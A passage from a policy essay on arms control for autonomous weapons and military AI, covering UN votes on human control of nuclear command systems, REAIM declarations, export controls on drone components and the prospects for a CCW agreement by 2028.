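Yet in 2025, six of the nine states that have nuclear weapons voted against a General Assembly resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. The six were France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The six may have objected partly to the wording, which covered all the systems through which warnings and orders travel, whereas the earlier pledges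 covered the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Much of the process leading to a decision to launch nuclear weapons is already automated. Satellites and radars detect launches, and computers assess them. Russia is also believed to maintain Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass on launch orders if an attack kills the leadership, reportedly with a small crew still involved. A ban on letting machines decide to launch would leave all the warning equipment in place. A president with a few minutes to act on a computer's alarm might have no better way of checking it than the Patriot crew had when it shot down a British Tornado jet.

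A treaty among states without nuclear weapons would achieve nothing here. But the United States and China could turn their pledge into a formal agreement without Russia, since each mainly needs to know what the other will do. According to Antena 3, American diplomats in Geneva said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control over autonomous weapons during the conference week. If the two leaders want to start with a rule that neither resists, the one in their pledge is the most obvious candidate.

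### Declarations and exchanges of information

Governments have also tried to set standards outside UN treaty negotiations. The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023, and both the United States and China endorsed its call to action. The second summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced a "blueprint" that 61 countries endorsed, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China signed.

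The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. They promised to review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee the uses with the most serious consequences, test systems throughout their service life and be able to switch off those that behave in unintended ways. The first version also included a promise of human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but the American government dropped that passage when it revised the text in November 2023.

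These documents do not ban any weapons, but legislators and journalists can use them to hold a ministry to its promises, as the American auditors did when they compared Pentagon projects with the department's own principles. The documents would be more useful if the signatories published evidence, such as how many weapons they reviewed each year, how many they rejected, and what went wrong in service. Few armed forces would release their test data, but they could release the counts without showing an enemy how to deceive a drone.

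The United States and India both proposed in September that states exchange information on how they apply the law to autonomous weapons. A year earlier, the United States had voted against a General Assembly resolution on informal exchanges about military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5. It may have disliked the forum more than the idea. Voluntary exchanges need few participants to be useful. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. Two rivals could agree on similar rules for uncrewed aircraft and boats, and set up a direct line for reporting malfunctions.

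### Controls on parts and suppliers

Exporting states could also restrict sales of weapon components. The Russian V2U drone contains an American computer module and other Western parts, years after governments imposed sanctions, so controls do not stop all shipments. They can still raise prices, but many of the parts are so cheap that the increase matters little. If smuggling tripled the price of a $100 computer, an army that wanted 100,000 of them would pay an extra $20 million. By comparison, Ukraine signed drone contracts worth $7.5 billion in half a year.

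Controls are more promising where there are few suppliers and no easy substitutes, as with advanced chips and combat footage. A ministry that shares its footage could require companies not to use it for software that attacks people. The rule would cover only new software, since nobody can take back what companies have already learned from the footage. A supplier can also refuse military uses, but one company's refusal can be short-lived in its effect, as the Pentagon's replacement of Claude showed.

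The Wassenaar Arrangement is a poor place to extend these controls because Russia is a member and decisions require consensus, but other exporters can coordinate outside it. For small drones, China would matter more than Russia or the United States because it makes many of the motors and batteries that both sides use in Ukraine. China has required licences for some drone exports since 2023, but it has a strong reason to keep selling, and its licences serve its own security rather than a shared limit on autonomy.

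### Which options have closed

A ban on the underlying technology is no longer possible, because companies sell small computers and cameras everywhere and developers have published capable recognition software that nobody can withdraw. A complete ban on weapons that choose their own targets is also impossible in practice, because it would take close-in guns from dozens of navies that have no adequate replacement. Secretary-General António Guterres's goal of a binding agreement by the end of 2026 can no longer be met either.

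Others could follow during the next two years. Before the conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots urged states to act "before these systems become entrenched in military practice" (Human Rights Watch, 2026). They are partly right, but drones are mostly not what becomes entrenched. Ukraine planned to make 7 million in 2026. If an army kept three months' supply, a rule about new drones would cover nearly its whole fleet within three months. A ship's gun, by contrast, may serve for decades.

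Training, organisations and expectations change more slowly. The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin limited operations by October 2027, more than a year before the expert group's mandate ends. By then the Pentagon may have officers whose careers depend on the weapons under discussion, and other governments will have noticed the new command.

In the invented assurance game from the discussion of rivalry, as switching costs rise, states stop holding back voluntarily well before they stop gaining from an agreement they could enforce. This suggests that delay would undermine declarations and non-binding texts, which rely on trust, before it undermines binding rules that states can verify. That is a problem for the Geneva process, which is most likely to produce a text that relies on trust.

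The ban on weapons that target people looks the most vulnerable of the ICRC's proposals. Drones that find infantry on their own would be valuable to any army short of soldiers, and once such drones had worked in battle, their owners would give up much more by signing. It is hard to judge how quickly the chance of a ban is shrinking because nobody has published reliable figures on how many of these drones are in use. The ban on unpredictable weapons should still be possible in 2028, since few governments defend them.

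Two years could also help. More accidents, or better evidence about them, might persuade governments that the weapons are less useful than they seemed, as happened with the Patriot's automatic mode after it killed allied airmen. A ceasefire in Ukraine would reduce the immediate need for autonomous drones, although it would also free both armies' suppliers to sell them abroad. American policy might change after the November 2028 election, but the next president takes office in January 2029, after the expert group's mandate ends.

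Any state will still be able to block agreement in 2028, as in 2026, because the group must adopt both the instrument and any recommendation on its legal form by consensus. The seven states that proposed negotiations can draft a treaty in the meantime without anyone's permission. If they had a complete text ready by late 2028, with the clauses on alliances and reciprocity that Russia's neighbours would want, they could offer it to the CCW first and take it to the General Assembly if Russia or the United States refused.
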